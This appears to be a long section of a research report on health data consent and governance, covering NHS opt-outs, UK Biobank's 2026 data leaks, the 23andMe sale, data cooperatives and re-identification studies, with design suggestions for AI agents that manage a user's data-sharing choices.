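An earlier episode shows how hard it is to interpret silence. In 2018 the NHS wrote to people with a type 2 opt-out to tell them it had become a national opt-out. NHS England had claimed that some GPs opted patients out without telling them. medConfidential replies that, if so, the letters would have produced complaints and a fall in opt-outs, and neither happened. But Tazare and colleagues cite an analysis of 2017 data suggesting that a small number of practices did opt patients out by default. Patients of those practices who threw the letter away would not have complained.

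The latest rise concerns Palantir, the US technology company that runs the NHS's Federated Data Platform. The minister James Frith told MPs in August 2026 that about 60,000 people had opted out over four months, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*. That is about 0.1 percent of the population. Frith blamed media interest and said he was worried about mistrust of the company. (He also wrote that the 2021 plan had raised the opt-out rate from below 1 percent, but it was already 2.77 percent just before the surge.)

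People who opted out to keep their records away from Palantir probably didn't succeed. In June the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on patient data, said in a statement that the national opt-out did not apply to the platform because the NHS was using it only to support care. In July the National Data Guardian removed that passage as outside the statement's scope. By the end of September, 44,000 people had instead filed objections under data protection law, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026).

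Many people don't know whether they are on the register. In Understanding Patient Data's survey of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026, 27 percent thought they had opted out, nearly five times the official rate in England, and 36 percent didn't know they could. Some of the 27 percent may have been thinking of a type 1 opt-out, but even if no one had both kinds, most people who thought they had opted out would be wrong.

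Opting out does not always express distrust. Among people who said they had opted out, 64 percent were confident that the NHS had strong protections for their data, compared with 52 percent of all respondents. An agent that found its user on the register could therefore infer that she had refused secondary use under that scheme, but not why, or how she would respond if researchers asked her directly. Her absence from the register would be even less informative, because she may believe she is on it. The agent could usefully help her check. People in the EU may need the same help once the opt-out in the European Health Data Space takes effect.

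### Why so few people change their choices

The simplest explanation is that people still agree with what they first chose. If so, they should give the same answer when asked again, but in the US biobank 40 percent did not. The CHRIS participants' agreement to share data may be more stable, since nearly all were willing from the start, but the number of changes can't establish that. Where preferences are stable, an agent can rely on an old instruction for years and need only ask about new kinds of requests.

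There is more evidence for inattention. Most CTRL users never came back after their first visit, EXCEED participants had forgotten what they agreed to, and millions of people in the UK seem to be wrong about their own opt-out. The timing of changes in CHRIS also fits, because people may correct a choice while they still remember the form and then stop thinking about it, though it would also fit stable preferences if the few people with doubts acted on them quickly. An agent whose user isn't paying attention can't treat her silence as confirmation, however long it lasts, so it has to show her the instruction again from time to time.

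Trust explains why the English opt-out figures barely move for years and then jump, which inattention alone does not. People who leave decisions to an institution have no reason to revisit their choices until they hear something that worries them. Campaigners also contributed to the 2021 surge by telling people what to do and by when. If a user's instruction rests on trust, its age matters less than what has happened since the user gave it. The agent should ask again after a data breach, a change of ownership or a new commercial partner, even if the instruction is only a week old.

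Trust and inattention probably work together, since people who trust an institution stop watching it until bad news makes them look again. Stable preferences seem the weakest general explanation, though they may well account for people at the extremes, who would share everything or nothing. A low change rate alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent is still acting as its user would want.

### How often an agent should ask again

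EXCEED participants generally thought two or three contacts a year would be the limit. Mayo Clinic's *For Participants* promises its biobank donors no more than two requests a year for more information, samples or participation in other studies. The people interviewed for ATHENA wanted to set the frequency themselves. Nobody appears to have tested which interval keeps instructions most accurate, so any schedule is partly a guess.

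One review a year would be a reasonable default, and the user could make reviews more or less frequent. The timing of changes in CHRIS suggests adding a check two or three weeks after she gives the instruction, when she still remembers what she meant by it. Events that might damage her trust should prompt a question whenever they occur. Notices about where her data has gone can be more frequent, since they don't require an answer and most CTRL users asked for them.

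A review should show the user real requests, such as two studies the agent accepted and one it declined in her name, and ask whether it got any of them wrong. The agent would learn more from this than from asking "Do you still want to help medical research?", which almost anyone would answer with a yes. The review should include refusals because the US donors who changed their minds had mostly become more permissive, and a user who never sees what her agent turned down can't tell it to accept more.

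If the user ignores the review, the agent can keep refusing what she told it to refuse, but it should stop sharing data under her old permission and hold new requests until she answers, because a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken share.

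## Biobank governance after participants have agreed

Someone who gives broad consent to a biobank leaves later decisions about her data to the people who run it. If her agent relays her consent, she will depend on those people for years. The agent therefore needs to know how they decide and what happens when a researcher breaks their rules.

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. They joined between 2006 and 2010 and agreed that researchers anywhere, in universities or companies, could use their data for health research in the public interest. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data.

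### How UK Biobank approves a study

UK Biobank (2026) describes its process in a report by an Oversight Committee, which its board set up after sellers offered participants' data online. A research team goes through these steps:

1. UK Biobank checks that the institution has a record of genuine health research and isn't in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. It also checks each researcher's background.
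2. The team submits a summary of its project and says which tier of data it needs. UK Biobank's data access committee, led by members of its board, decides. It can first consult ethics advisers or a group of participants.
3. The institution signs a contract, usually for three years. It may not pass the data on, and it must delete any copies when the project ends.
4. The researchers analyse the data in a secure research environment, which here means a cloud platform that UK Biobank controls. Until 2024 most of them could download the data instead.
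5. UK Biobank publishes a summary of the project. The team reports every year and must publish its findings.
6. UK Biobank compares the team's publications and patents with the project it approved. It can suspend or ban institutions that break the contract.

According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026), an NHS research ethics committee approved UK Biobank as a whole in 2021, and UK Biobank grants individual projects access under that approval. A team can therefore truthfully say that its project has ethics approval even though no NHS committee has read the proposal.

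The All of Us Research Program, run by the US National Institutes of Health, approves researchers rather than projects. Once their institution has signed an agreement, researchers verify their identity, complete training and accept a code of conduct. They can then start projects without a committee approving each one, but they must post a public description of each project. A board can review any that might stigmatise a group. Both All of Us and UK Biobank publish lists of projects, but the All of Us list, unlike UK Biobank's, can include projects that nobody has individually approved.

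### Insurers and other contested users

In 2023 The Observer reported that UK Biobank had let firms in the insurance sector use de-identified data. Years earlier, the project's website had promised that insurers would not get even anonymised data. UK Biobank replied that the promise no longer applied because it came before recruitment formally began. The leaflets that volunteers later received allowed companies to do health research, but didn't mention insurers or correct the old promise.

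UK Biobank is probably right about what the volunteers signed. But a volunteer who remembered the promise on the website had no reason to think it had lapsed. An agent could help by saving both the consent form and the data holder's public statements on the day its user agrees.

The next two disputes were about who the researchers were. Rocher and Morley recount that in 2024 a team promoting racist pseudoscience was caught on film claiming to have obtained the data. UK Biobank dismissed the Guardian's report as unfounded in *A message to our participants* (2024). In 2025, intelligence officials expressed concern that one in five successful applications came from China. The consent allowed this because it covered researchers worldwide on equal terms, though participants may not have pictured it. UK Biobank had encouraged applications from China with a meeting in Beijing in 2019.

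Few of them left. The stories about insurers led to 31 confirmed withdrawals and the stories about China to 166.

### Data on GitHub and on a Chinese marketplace

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some UK Biobank researchers accidentally published participants' data with it. The Guardian reported in March 2026 that UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices to have such data removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. One file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

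UK Biobank had known about the problem since 2022. Its chief executive, Collins (2026), told participants that there had been no hack or data breach, and that if there had been, "you would have heard about it from us." He listed the remedies, including compulsory training, a tool for checking code and daily searches for exposed files, and said UK Biobank had done everything it should.

A month later, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered analysis services or public statistics, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, including one that described records for all 500,000. UK Biobank traced the three listings to projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researchers said that someone not registered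 on the project had used a registered researcher's account. The third case remained unexplained when the committee reported in June.

The sellers got the data out through a gap that UK Biobank already knew about. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers take out their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. In 2025, UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed to keep GP records off the platform until such a check existed, but the rest of the data stayed on it without one. The campaign group medConfidential pointed out in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), published the month before the listings came to light, that the platform seemed to have no output checks and that nobody independent had assessed it.

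UK Biobank follows a widely used framework called the Five Safes. The events of 2026 exposed a weakness in each part of it.

| Safeguard | UK Biobank's version | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Researchers don't get names, addresses or NHS numbers. | The Guardian matched a volunteer to her record using two facts about her. |
| Safe projects | Only health research in the public interest gets approval. | The data for sale came from approved projects. |
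| Safe people | UK Biobank vets every researcher. | People it had not vetted used a researcher's account. |
| Safe settings | Contracts require security, and most work now takes place on the platform. | About 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting data they downloaded earlier. |
| Safe outputs | UK Biobank reviews publications. | Nobody screened the files that left the platform. |

A minister told MPs about the incident on 23 April, nine days after the tip-off and before UK Biobank had contacted participants directly. UK Biobank posted a notice on its website at the same time, started emailing participants five days later, and sent the last letters on 7 May. The Oversight Committee found that this delay upset participants more than anything else. Collins apologised, and UK Biobank accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations.

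UK Biobank banned the hospitals and closed the platform to everyone. Collins (2026) told researchers in *UKB-RAP* that access would return in phases from September, without downloads at first, and only for institutions that had met their obligations to delete old data. The platform was still closed in mid-September. By December, the University of Manchester was inviting researchers to hear about a staged reopening (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026). Some honest researchers reported missing thesis deadlines because of the closure.

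UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but a firm working for it obtained an extract of participants' records from one listing, and another buyer might have done the same. The investigators also relied on the hospitals' accounts, which they could not verify, and Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) records a minister admitting that UK Biobank couldn't be entirely sure what the listings had included.

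The committee was not very independent either. All five members already sat on UK Biobank's board or its committees, and one chaired the committee that approves access. The secretary was UK Biobank's top lawyer, who was also one of the executives interviewed. The committee did appoint an outside risk expert, who concluded that UK Biobank might never have noticed the sales without the tip-off.

### The sale of 23andMe

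23andMe sold DNA tests to about 15 million people, most of whom agreed to let it use their data for research. The company warned in its privacy statement that a bankruptcy or sale could transfer customers' data to a new owner, and said that the statement would still apply. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Bankruptcy filings are public, so people could learn of it without an investigation, and California's attorney general had reminded customers two days earlier that they could delete their data.

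The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, won a second round with $305 million. More than half of the US states went to court, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's express consent to sell their genetic data. 23andMe said its privacy policies allowed the sale, and the court approved it in June. TTAM promised to keep those policies, set up a privacy advisory board and let customers delete their data.

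About 1.9 million 23andMe customers, or one in eight, had asked the company to delete their data by June. After the Xianyu listings, UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 participants, and only 158 had confirmed that they were leaving by 22 May. People may forgive a charity more readily than a bankrupt company, but these figures can't show how much of the difference comes from trust. Officials had also urged 23andMe's customers to consider deletion, which they could request online, whereas UK Biobank told participants that the incident was under control and gave undecided people more information before processing a withdrawal.

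### Foresight and the pandemic records

Data can also stay with the same holder while its purpose changes. Foresight is an AI model that predicts a patient's future diagnoses and other health events from past ones. Researchers trained it inside NHS England's secure environment on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England had brought these records together for COVID-19 research without asking patients individually.

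The researchers announced the model in May 2025. GP leaders said that nobody had consulted them, and questioned whether approvals for COVID-19 research covered training the model. NHS England had defended the project, saying the data was de-identified and stayed in the secure environment. It paused the project in June while it reviewed the complaint.

Over a year later, the campaign group medConfidential is still not satisfied with the project. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it says that the project broke the rules and that the team's 2026 preprint contains no results because the team had not asked for checks on any outputs before the pause. It also asks what the 2025 claims of success were based on. The group is not neutral, but that question should be easy to answer with documents.

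The group also argues that a large model may contain patient data in a form that nobody can check. UK Biobank's committee shares part of this worry, noting that someone might prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records. If so, a secure environment that screens tables of results would not do enough to protect the records used to train a model.

Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reports that in February the government approved the transfer of the coded GP records collected for the pandemic to UK Biobank. The volunteers had agreed to let UK Biobank follow their health through their records, so for them the transfer carries out what they signed. medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) objects that the NHS collected these records on a promise to use them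 only for the pandemic. The transfer can fit the volunteers' consent and still break the NHS's promise, because the consent covered what UK Biobank could receive and the promise covered what the NHS could do with the records.

### How much the cases prove

Most of these problems became known because a journalist, a campaigner or an anonymous researcher spoke up. The cases show that a safeguard can fail, and sometimes how, but not how often. Three listings among thousands of approved projects might be nearly all the misuse, or only the part that someone advertised publicly.

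UK Biobank says it knows of no participant identified against their will in 14 years. Its report gives this as a rate of less than one in 500,000, but that counts only the cases UK Biobank has heard about, and someone who identified a neighbour in a leaked file would be unlikely to report it.

Large, famous collections also attract more scrutiny. UK Biobank traced one listing to a project by matching the codes in a screenshot to the data it had supplied. A small university study might be unable to do that, and might have no campaign group reading its documents. An agent shouldn't conclude that such a study is safer just because it has never been in the news.

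### What an agent could check

An agent can easily check whether a project appears on a public register. If the entry gives a different institution or purpose from the message, something is wrong. The entry may also reveal that a "partner" mentioned in the message is a drug company. But the register can't show who is actually using the data, and even UK Biobank didn't know that strangers were using its researchers' accounts.

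The agent can also check whether the sender should know who its user is. UK Biobank never gives researchers participants' names or contact details, so the agent should be suspicious if a researcher, rather than UK Biobank itself, contacts a participant.

A secure environment deserves more weight than a contract because it limits what researchers can do, not only what they promise to do. But UK Biobank's platform was in use throughout the period when the sellers took the data, so the agent should ask whether researchers can take out individual records, whether anyone checks files before they leave, and whether an outside body has tested these controls. UK Biobank has made outside assurance a condition of reopening its platform (*When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*), and an agent could ask other requesters for the same assurance. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee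 report into data security*, Rocher recommends going further with systems such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers send their code to the data and never handle the records.

An agent cannot verify that a university has deleted its copy, that a researcher has kept to the approved purpose, or that nobody has saved a leaked file, and often the biobank can't either. Rocher points out that no audit can recover data that has already leaked online. The agent should present any assurances on these points to its user as the requester's promises, and give them little weight when a leak would do lasting harm.

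For the sleep study, that would favour a counter-offer. The agent could suggest that the user agree only if her data goes into an environment where the drug company can work on it but can't take a copy, and where outputs are checked. The university may refuse, but she would still learn something from its answer.

### When a trusted holder changes owner or purpose

When an agent learns that an organization holding its user's data is up for sale, it should stop sending new data and tell the user who the likely buyer is, how the original terms apply to a sale, and how long she has to act.

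Deleting data the holder already has is a harder decision, because the user can't undo it. A 23andMe customer who deleted her data in March 2025 may have feared that a drug company would buy it, and Regeneron was set to do so until a nonprofit outbid it. If she had waited and Regeneron had won, a company she never chose would have held her genetic data. An agent can't predict the outcome of an auction, so it should ask the user whether to delete. If she might be hard to reach, it should ask in advance whether she wants her data deleted if the holder is put up for sale.

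A change of purpose is easier to miss, because often nobody writes to the participants. GP leaders say they weren't consulted about Foresight, and a patient's agent would have had even less information. The agent can compare the data holder's current register and privacy notice with the copies it saved when its user agreed. It should tell the user if the holder starts to train AI models on her data, link it to new records or give a new kind of recipient access, even if the original wording is broad enough to allow the change.

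An agent shouldn't withdraw its user from a biobank whenever something goes wrong, since most UK Biobank participants stayed after learning that something had gone wrong there. UK Biobank also offers three levels of withdrawal, from no further contact to the deletion of data and samples. If the user says "I've had enough of them," she may only want the letters to stop, so the agent should ask what she means before it requests the destruction of her samples.

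## Data cooperatives and other bodies that decide for their members

Members of a data cooperative elect the people who run it. People who give data to a biobank can usually leave it, but they don't normally have that vote. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) defines a data cooperative as an organisation whose members own it, contribute data voluntarily, jointly control how the data is used and share the benefits, while each still owns her own data. If a user belonged to one, her agent could rely on it to do some of the checking of requesters.

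### How a cooperative handles a study

The Swiss non-profit cooperative MIDATA, founded in 2015, works roughly like this:

1. A person opens an account and stores health data on MIDATA's encrypted platform.
2. If she lives in Switzerland, she can also apply to become a member. Members vote at a general assembly on the articles of association, the board and the auditors, according to MIDATA's *Become a member*.
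3. When researchers ask for data, an ethics board elected by the members reviews the request.
4. Each person decides whether to share her own data with the study.
5. She can withdraw her data at any time. MIDATA puts any net profit back into its services.

The third and fourth steps follow a New York Times article by Zoë Hitzig, which MIDATA's *My Data* quotes, and most of the rest comes from MIDATA's *About us*. Members vote on who runs MIDATA and under what rules, but their votes don't commit anyone's data to a study, so a member can decline without persuading the others. Someone who has an account but never joins the cooperative can share data but can't vote on how MIDATA works. An agent that helps its user open an account should tell her this.

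Cooperatives typically give each member one vote, though some may divide power differently. Fink (2024) notes that a cooperative's board owes its members duties of care and loyalty, which most users can't count on from the company behind their agent.

### Unions, trusts and data altruism

Several other kinds of body act as intermediaries between people and those who want their data. The table follows Mendonça and colleagues' comparison and adds EU data altruism organisations.

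| Body | Who decides | What the individual keeps | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | The members, usually with one vote each | Control over her own data | Members, through services, shared findings and sometimes money |
| Data union | Negotiators with a mandate from members | Some control, with the focus on terms for outsiders | Members, through payment or better privacy terms |
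| Data trust | Trustees, under a trust deed | Less control, in return for legal protection | The people the deed names |
| Data altruism organisation | The organisation, within each person's consent | The right to withdraw consent | The public |

The EU created the legal category of data altruism in the Data Governance Act. Rossi (2025), in *One Form to Rule Them All*, explains that donors give data for a purpose of general interest, such as health research, and receive nothing beyond compensation for their costs. The organisations that handle the data work on a not-for-profit basis, and the definition does not give donors a vote.

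The act also requires the European Commission to produce a common consent form for all member states. The Commission must do this through an implementing act, as the Czech regulator CTU explains in *Data altruism*. Rossi wrote in 2025 that little was known about how the form might work. She proposes dynamic consent, with permissions in a standard format that every organisation's software would interpret in the same way. An agent could compare such a form with its user's instructions before the user signs it.

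Data altruism might also help the user who said "not companies". Under the European Health Data Space, she may have to choose between refusing all research and refusing none, but Rossi points out that someone who has opted out could still share selectively through data altruism. She could opt out and then offer her sleep data only to universities.

She would have few organisations to choose from. Only one had registered in the EU by May 2025, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025). Ireland's Elec-tariffs.ie became the fourth in early 2026, according to Law Society Gazette's *CCPC registers first 'data-altruism' body*. Judging by its name, it deals with electricity prices. Spain's *National Public Register of Recognised Data Altruism Organisations* lists DATALOG, a Barcelona association that supports scientific research.

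Many people are willing to give such data. Rossi describes Corona Data Donation, a German app that collected resting heart rate, step counts and sleep duration from the wearables of more than half a million residents over two and a half years. That is close to what the sleep study needs, and researchers got it without a cooperative, though the pandemic probably helped a lot.

### The argument for bargaining together

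Data cooperatives are usually compared to credit unions, which are banks that their customers own. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) credits this model to Hardjono and Pentland, who proposed in 2019 that members should own the curation and analysis of their pooled data.

A group can afford inspections that one person can't, because hiring an expert to examine a university's security costs the same whether one person or 20,000 people rely on the findings. A group also has more bargaining power. If one user asks that the drug company never get a copy of her data, the university can leave her out of the study. If a group that makes up a fifth of the sample asks for the same thing, leaving them out is harder.

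Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) similarly argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that trusted organisations should negotiate with AI companies over payment, later uses and reporting on behalf of large groups of information producers. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero and its producers earn little. Vincent, Prewitt and Li also want governments to clarify what antitrust law allows, because suppliers who band together may break it.

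Pooling data has helped workers in at least one dispute. *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship* (Powar, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) describes Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers request their data from companies and then pools it. The organisation extends an approach its founders used in a case against Uber, which the drivers won in the UK Supreme Court. Duncan (2023) observes in *Data protection beyond data rights* that collective bodies like this build on the rights each person already has.

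Data cooperatives will find it harder to pressure a medical study than a company like Uber. Uber needs drivers, but a university that dislikes a cooperative's terms can recruit other volunteers. The European Health Data Space will also give European universities another source of data.

### MIDATA, Salus and LunaDNA

Most of what is known about health data cooperatives comes from the cooperatives themselves. MIDATA's *Research & Partners* describes a Bern project in which patients record their weight and fitness after a gastric bypass, a Zurich project that tests treatments for multiple sclerosis, and an allergy app. These examples suggest that many people come to MIDATA because they want a particular app or their hospital uses one, not because they want to govern a cooperative. MIDATA was still active in 2026, but its own descriptions give no membership or income figures.

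Salus Coop in Barcelona is a standard example of a data cooperative. In *Still unproven*, Tempini and Doughty (2024) interviewed managers there and at the Liverpool Civic Data Cooperative, for what they believe might be the first independent empirical study of health data cooperatives. They found problems specific to the cooperative model but no specific strategies for dealing with them, partly because the managers had more urgent problems. They call the model "largely unproven". They also found no earlier independent research on the leading cooperatives, and membership and income figures for Salus are hard to find.

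LunaDNA, an American company, is much better documented because it had to file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It gave people shares in exchange for their health data and hoped to pay them dividends from researchers' access fees. Its manager also ran rare-disease programmes with the drug companies Takeda and Biogen.

LunaDNA's *Preliminary Offering Circular* (2021) values a whole genome at $21, prescription reports at 28 cents and 20 days of fitness-tracker data at 14 cents. At those rates, the user in the example would have received shares worth less than $8 for three years of heart-rate and sleep data plus her medication list. (The price list didn't include phone-use logs.) By the end of November 2021, members had earned about 823,000 shares, so LunaDNA valued all the data they had contributed at about $58,000.

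LunaDNA's *Semi-Annual Report on Form 1-SA* gives revenue of $214,890 for the first half of 2022, up from $39,021 a year earlier. At the end of that period, however, LunaDNA had no cash and still owed its manager $171,015. RARE Daily's *LunaDNA Shutting Down* (2024) reports that LunaDNA announced it would close on 31 January 2024.

Williams called LunaDNA a co-op when it opened in 2018, in *Co-op Lets Users Barter DNA and Health Information for Shares*, but it didn't meet Mendonça and colleagues' definition of one. Members had no vote on its management. A separate company, LunaPBC, ran it, could change most of the rules without asking members, and owed them no fiduciary duty. LunaPBC was entitled to half of the net revenue and nearly everything that non-profit researchers paid, so any dividends to members would have come mainly from what companies paid. Even members who disliked companies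 would have gained financially if companies bought more access.

LunaDNA's failure is therefore better evidence about the money in health data than about democratic control. One person's health data was worth so little that a cooperative would probably do better to bargain over who gets a copy and what researchers report back than over payment. An agent should also check an organisation's articles for voting rights rather than assume that anything called a "cooperative" grants them.

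A cooperative's inspections also have limits, because it can vet a university thoroughly and still not know what happens to data on the university's computers. Powar and colleagues found that data intermediaries mostly depend on contracts and law to control what recipients do with data. Their examples include Device Analyzer, a now-defunct Android app that collected records of phone use for researchers. Slow manual transfers and institutional contracts limited how much sensitive data it could share.

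### Low turnout and outvoted members

Mendonça and colleagues name member engagement as one of the main challenges for data cooperatives. Few people used the consent platforms described earlier to change a choice about their own data, and probably even fewer would attend an assembly about everyone's data. If only 300 of a cooperative's 10,000 members vote, a majority of 151 can decide for all of them.

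Even with high turnout, votes on studies would override many members' choices if they bound everyone. In the consent trial described earlier, 43 percent of the Californian patients shared their vital signs with companies, and about 63 percent shared them with non-profit institutions other than their own. A cooperative of such patients would vote against company studies, although 43 percent of its members would have shared their data. It would vote for non-profit studies and so share the data of more than a third of its members against their wishes.

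These votes are hypothetical, but they show why it matters that MIDATA leaves the final choice to each person. Its members can still lose a vote on the rules. For example, a majority might elect an ethics board that approves more company studies, and members who object would then have more requests to refuse.

### Three ways to connect agents to a cooperative

An agent could work with a cooperative in at least three ways. MIDATA already uses a version of the first, but people make the final decision.

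| Arrangement | What the cooperative does | What the agent does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Rejects unsuitable studies and negotiates terms | Answers the remaining requests or defers to its user | Tried with people deciding; using an agent is a proposal |
| Delegated voting | Holds the vote | Votes for its user | Proposal |
| Cooperative-run agent | Provides the agent and sets its rules | Answers requests for members | Proposal |

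Screening studies looks like the best place for a cooperative to start. The cooperative can find out what "partner" means in the sleep study, and the agent can consider whether its user would accept it. The agent must not treat the cooperative's approval as the user's own. The user may also want the agent to check a sample of the studies the cooperative rejected.

If agents voted, turnout would no longer be a problem, but a few technology companies might gain a lot of influence. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 members use assistants from the same provider. A small change in how its model interprets "I'm glad to help medical research" could then decide an election. Mistakes would also affect more people than when an agent responds to a study for one user, because a vote affects every member's data. It would be safer for the agent to summarise the ballot, suggest a vote and let its user cast it.

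A cooperative that ran its own agent would remove one conflict of interest, because the agent's provider would answer to the members. It might create another if the cooperative earned money from each study its agent accepted. Cost is also an obstacle. LunaDNA's manager spent $105,802 on its behalf in half a year, mostly on storage and administration, and an agent that reads thousands of people's records would add to such expenses.

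Members would also need a way to take their instructions elsewhere. The Platform for Engaging Everyone Responsibly, the tool with a matrix of permissions mentioned earlier, began moving its communities to LunaDNA in 2020. Anyone who followed had to find another platform less than four years later. An agent should therefore keep its own copy of the instructions its user has given a cooperative.

### When members approve a study and one refuses

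Suppose the user in the example belongs to a cooperative that has negotiated with the university. The drug company may now analyse the data only in a secure environment and can't take a copy. The ethics board approves the study, and 70 percent of members vote in favour. Her agent still has a record of her saying that she doesn't want to help companies.

If the cooperative works like MIDATA, the vote only allows the researchers to ask for her consent. It gives the agent some reason to believe that the study is genuine and the terms are decent, but the agent can't learn from it why she objects to companies or whether the new terms would satisfy her. The agent should show her the terms, mention the vote without using it to pressure her, and send nothing until she answers.

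Where a cooperative's votes bind every member, a member's data may already be on its servers, so her agent can't protect her by declining to send it. The agent would have to object or withdraw the data before the study begins, and she may lose something by leaving. LunaDNA, for instance, cancelled members' shares without payment if they deleted the data behind them. The agent should explain such terms before she joins. In the EU, a majority vote also couldn't replace her explicit consent where the study relies on that consent.

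A cooperative might reject a study that one of its members wants to join. Her agent could send her data directly to the university, but if enough agents did that, the university could recruit members one at a time and ignore the cooperative's terms. The agent should ask whether she would rather hold out with the other members. The cooperative could also ask members to promise not to make separate deals while it negotiates, perhaps for three months. This promise would delay some sharing she wants, but it wouldn't cause her data to be shared with anyone she has refused.

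## Re-identification studies of health and behavioural data

Biobanks, cooperatives and privacy laws all rely on de-identification, and people are more willing to share data they believe nobody can trace. But a record without a name may still match only one person, and anyone who knows enough about that person may recognise it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how often records can be re-identified this way. Their success rates range from 2 records in 15,000 to nearly every record, largely because some researchers started with much more information than others.

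### Birth date, sex and postcode

Suppose a US dataset leaves out names but gives everyone's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. With about 32,000 ZIP codes, 29,200 birth dates in eighty years (ignoring leap years) and two sexes, there are 32,000 × 29,200 × 2, or about 1.87 billion, possible combinations for a population of about 330 million.

If people were spread evenly and at random across those combinations, each person would share theirs with an average of 330 million ÷ 1.87 billion ≈ 0.18 others. When the expected number of others is λ, the chance that there are none is e^−λ, which here is about 84 percent, so the three facts together would be unique to roughly five in six Americans.

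The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made the best-known estimate, 87 percent, in 2000. Many still cite it, including Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Sweeney used the 1990 census, when the United States had about 249 million people, and the same calculation for that population gives nearly the same answer.

But the population isn't spread evenly across postcodes. In a postcode with 5,000 residents, about 92 percent would be unique, and in one with 50,000, only about 42 percent. Because many people live in crowded postcodes, the true figure should be lower than the simple calculation suggests. Philippe Golle recalculated it in 2006 and got about 63 percent.

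### From a unique record to a name

A unique record does no harm until someone links it to a second source with overlapping data. For a user's sleep data, that source might be an employer's records from a fitness programme. The link reveals the user's name only if the second source includes it and the match is correct.

The classic case met all of these conditions. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) describes how a Massachusetts agency released insurance claims for 135,000 patients in the 1990s. The claims included birth date, postcode and sex, as did a voter list that anyone could buy for $20. Sweeney used the list to find the record of the state's governor, William Weld.

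She could not be certain it was his. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives a formula for the probability that such a match is right. In a population of n people, each with a chance p of fitting the description, it is (1 − (1 − p)^n) ÷ np. In the evenly spread example np is 0.18, so a match would be right about 92 percent of the time. That is higher than 84 percent because someone who has to pick between two people still guesses right half the time.

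Rocher and colleagues' model gives a 58 percent likelihood that Weld was unique and a 77 percent chance that Sweeney had the right man. The chance would have been 99.8 percent if the records had also listed his number of children, five.

The same study is the source of the much-quoted figure that 15 demographic facts would correctly identify 99.98 percent of Americans. Rocher and colleagues calculated it for Massachusetts, and it measures uniqueness, so anyone trying to name a person this way would still have to know those facts about her. The study does more to weaken a common defence of de-identified data, that a match proves little when the dataset covers only a small part of the population. Even when trained on a 1 percent sample of US census records, the model could pick out records that were almost certainly unique in the whole population, and it was wrong about only 5 percent of them.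 The university therefore can't reassure the user just by saying that few people are in its study.

### Step counts and heartbeats

Her request doesn't mention demographics, so it matters whether watch readings alone can identify someone. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used data from a US health survey whose participants wore a motion sensor on the hip for a week. The researchers trained software on each person's data from Monday to Wednesday, then used it to find the same people in the Thursday and Friday data. The table shows the results for the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 survey.

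| Information used for the match | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Six demographic facts only | 81% |
| Activity only, in 20-minute totals | 6% |
| Activity only, in daily totals | 0.2% |
| Demographics and 20-minute totals | 95% |
| Demographics and daily totals | 87% |

Age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth accounted for most of the 95 percent match rate that news of this study usually starts with. Those six facts single out most people in a group of 4,720, but each combination would fit far more people in a whole country. Activity data alone matched only 6 percent, which is still almost 300 times better than guessing. All of these matches were to record numbers, and the software had data from both halves of the same week for everybody.

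Finer signals identify people much better. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies that tried to recognise people from sensors such as heart monitors and motion trackers. Of the 57 studies that reported the share of people correctly identified, 53 correctly identified between 86 and 100 percent. Studies that reported how much data they needed put it at between one second and five minutes. In one study, software recognised five firefighters from single heartbeats, in some cases six months after it had first learned their heartbeats.

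However, results from five firefighters may not hold for a larger population. All but four of the 72 studies had fewer than 100 participants, and the largest had 421. Chikwetu and colleagues say that matching two recordings re-identifies someone only if one of the recordings comes with an identifier. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, call such matching "pseudo-reidentification". They list accuracies of 56 to 97 percent for wearables, about 87 percent for continuous glucose monitors and 91 percent or more for electrocardiograms, but they consider it very unlikely that outsiders will re-identify anyone.

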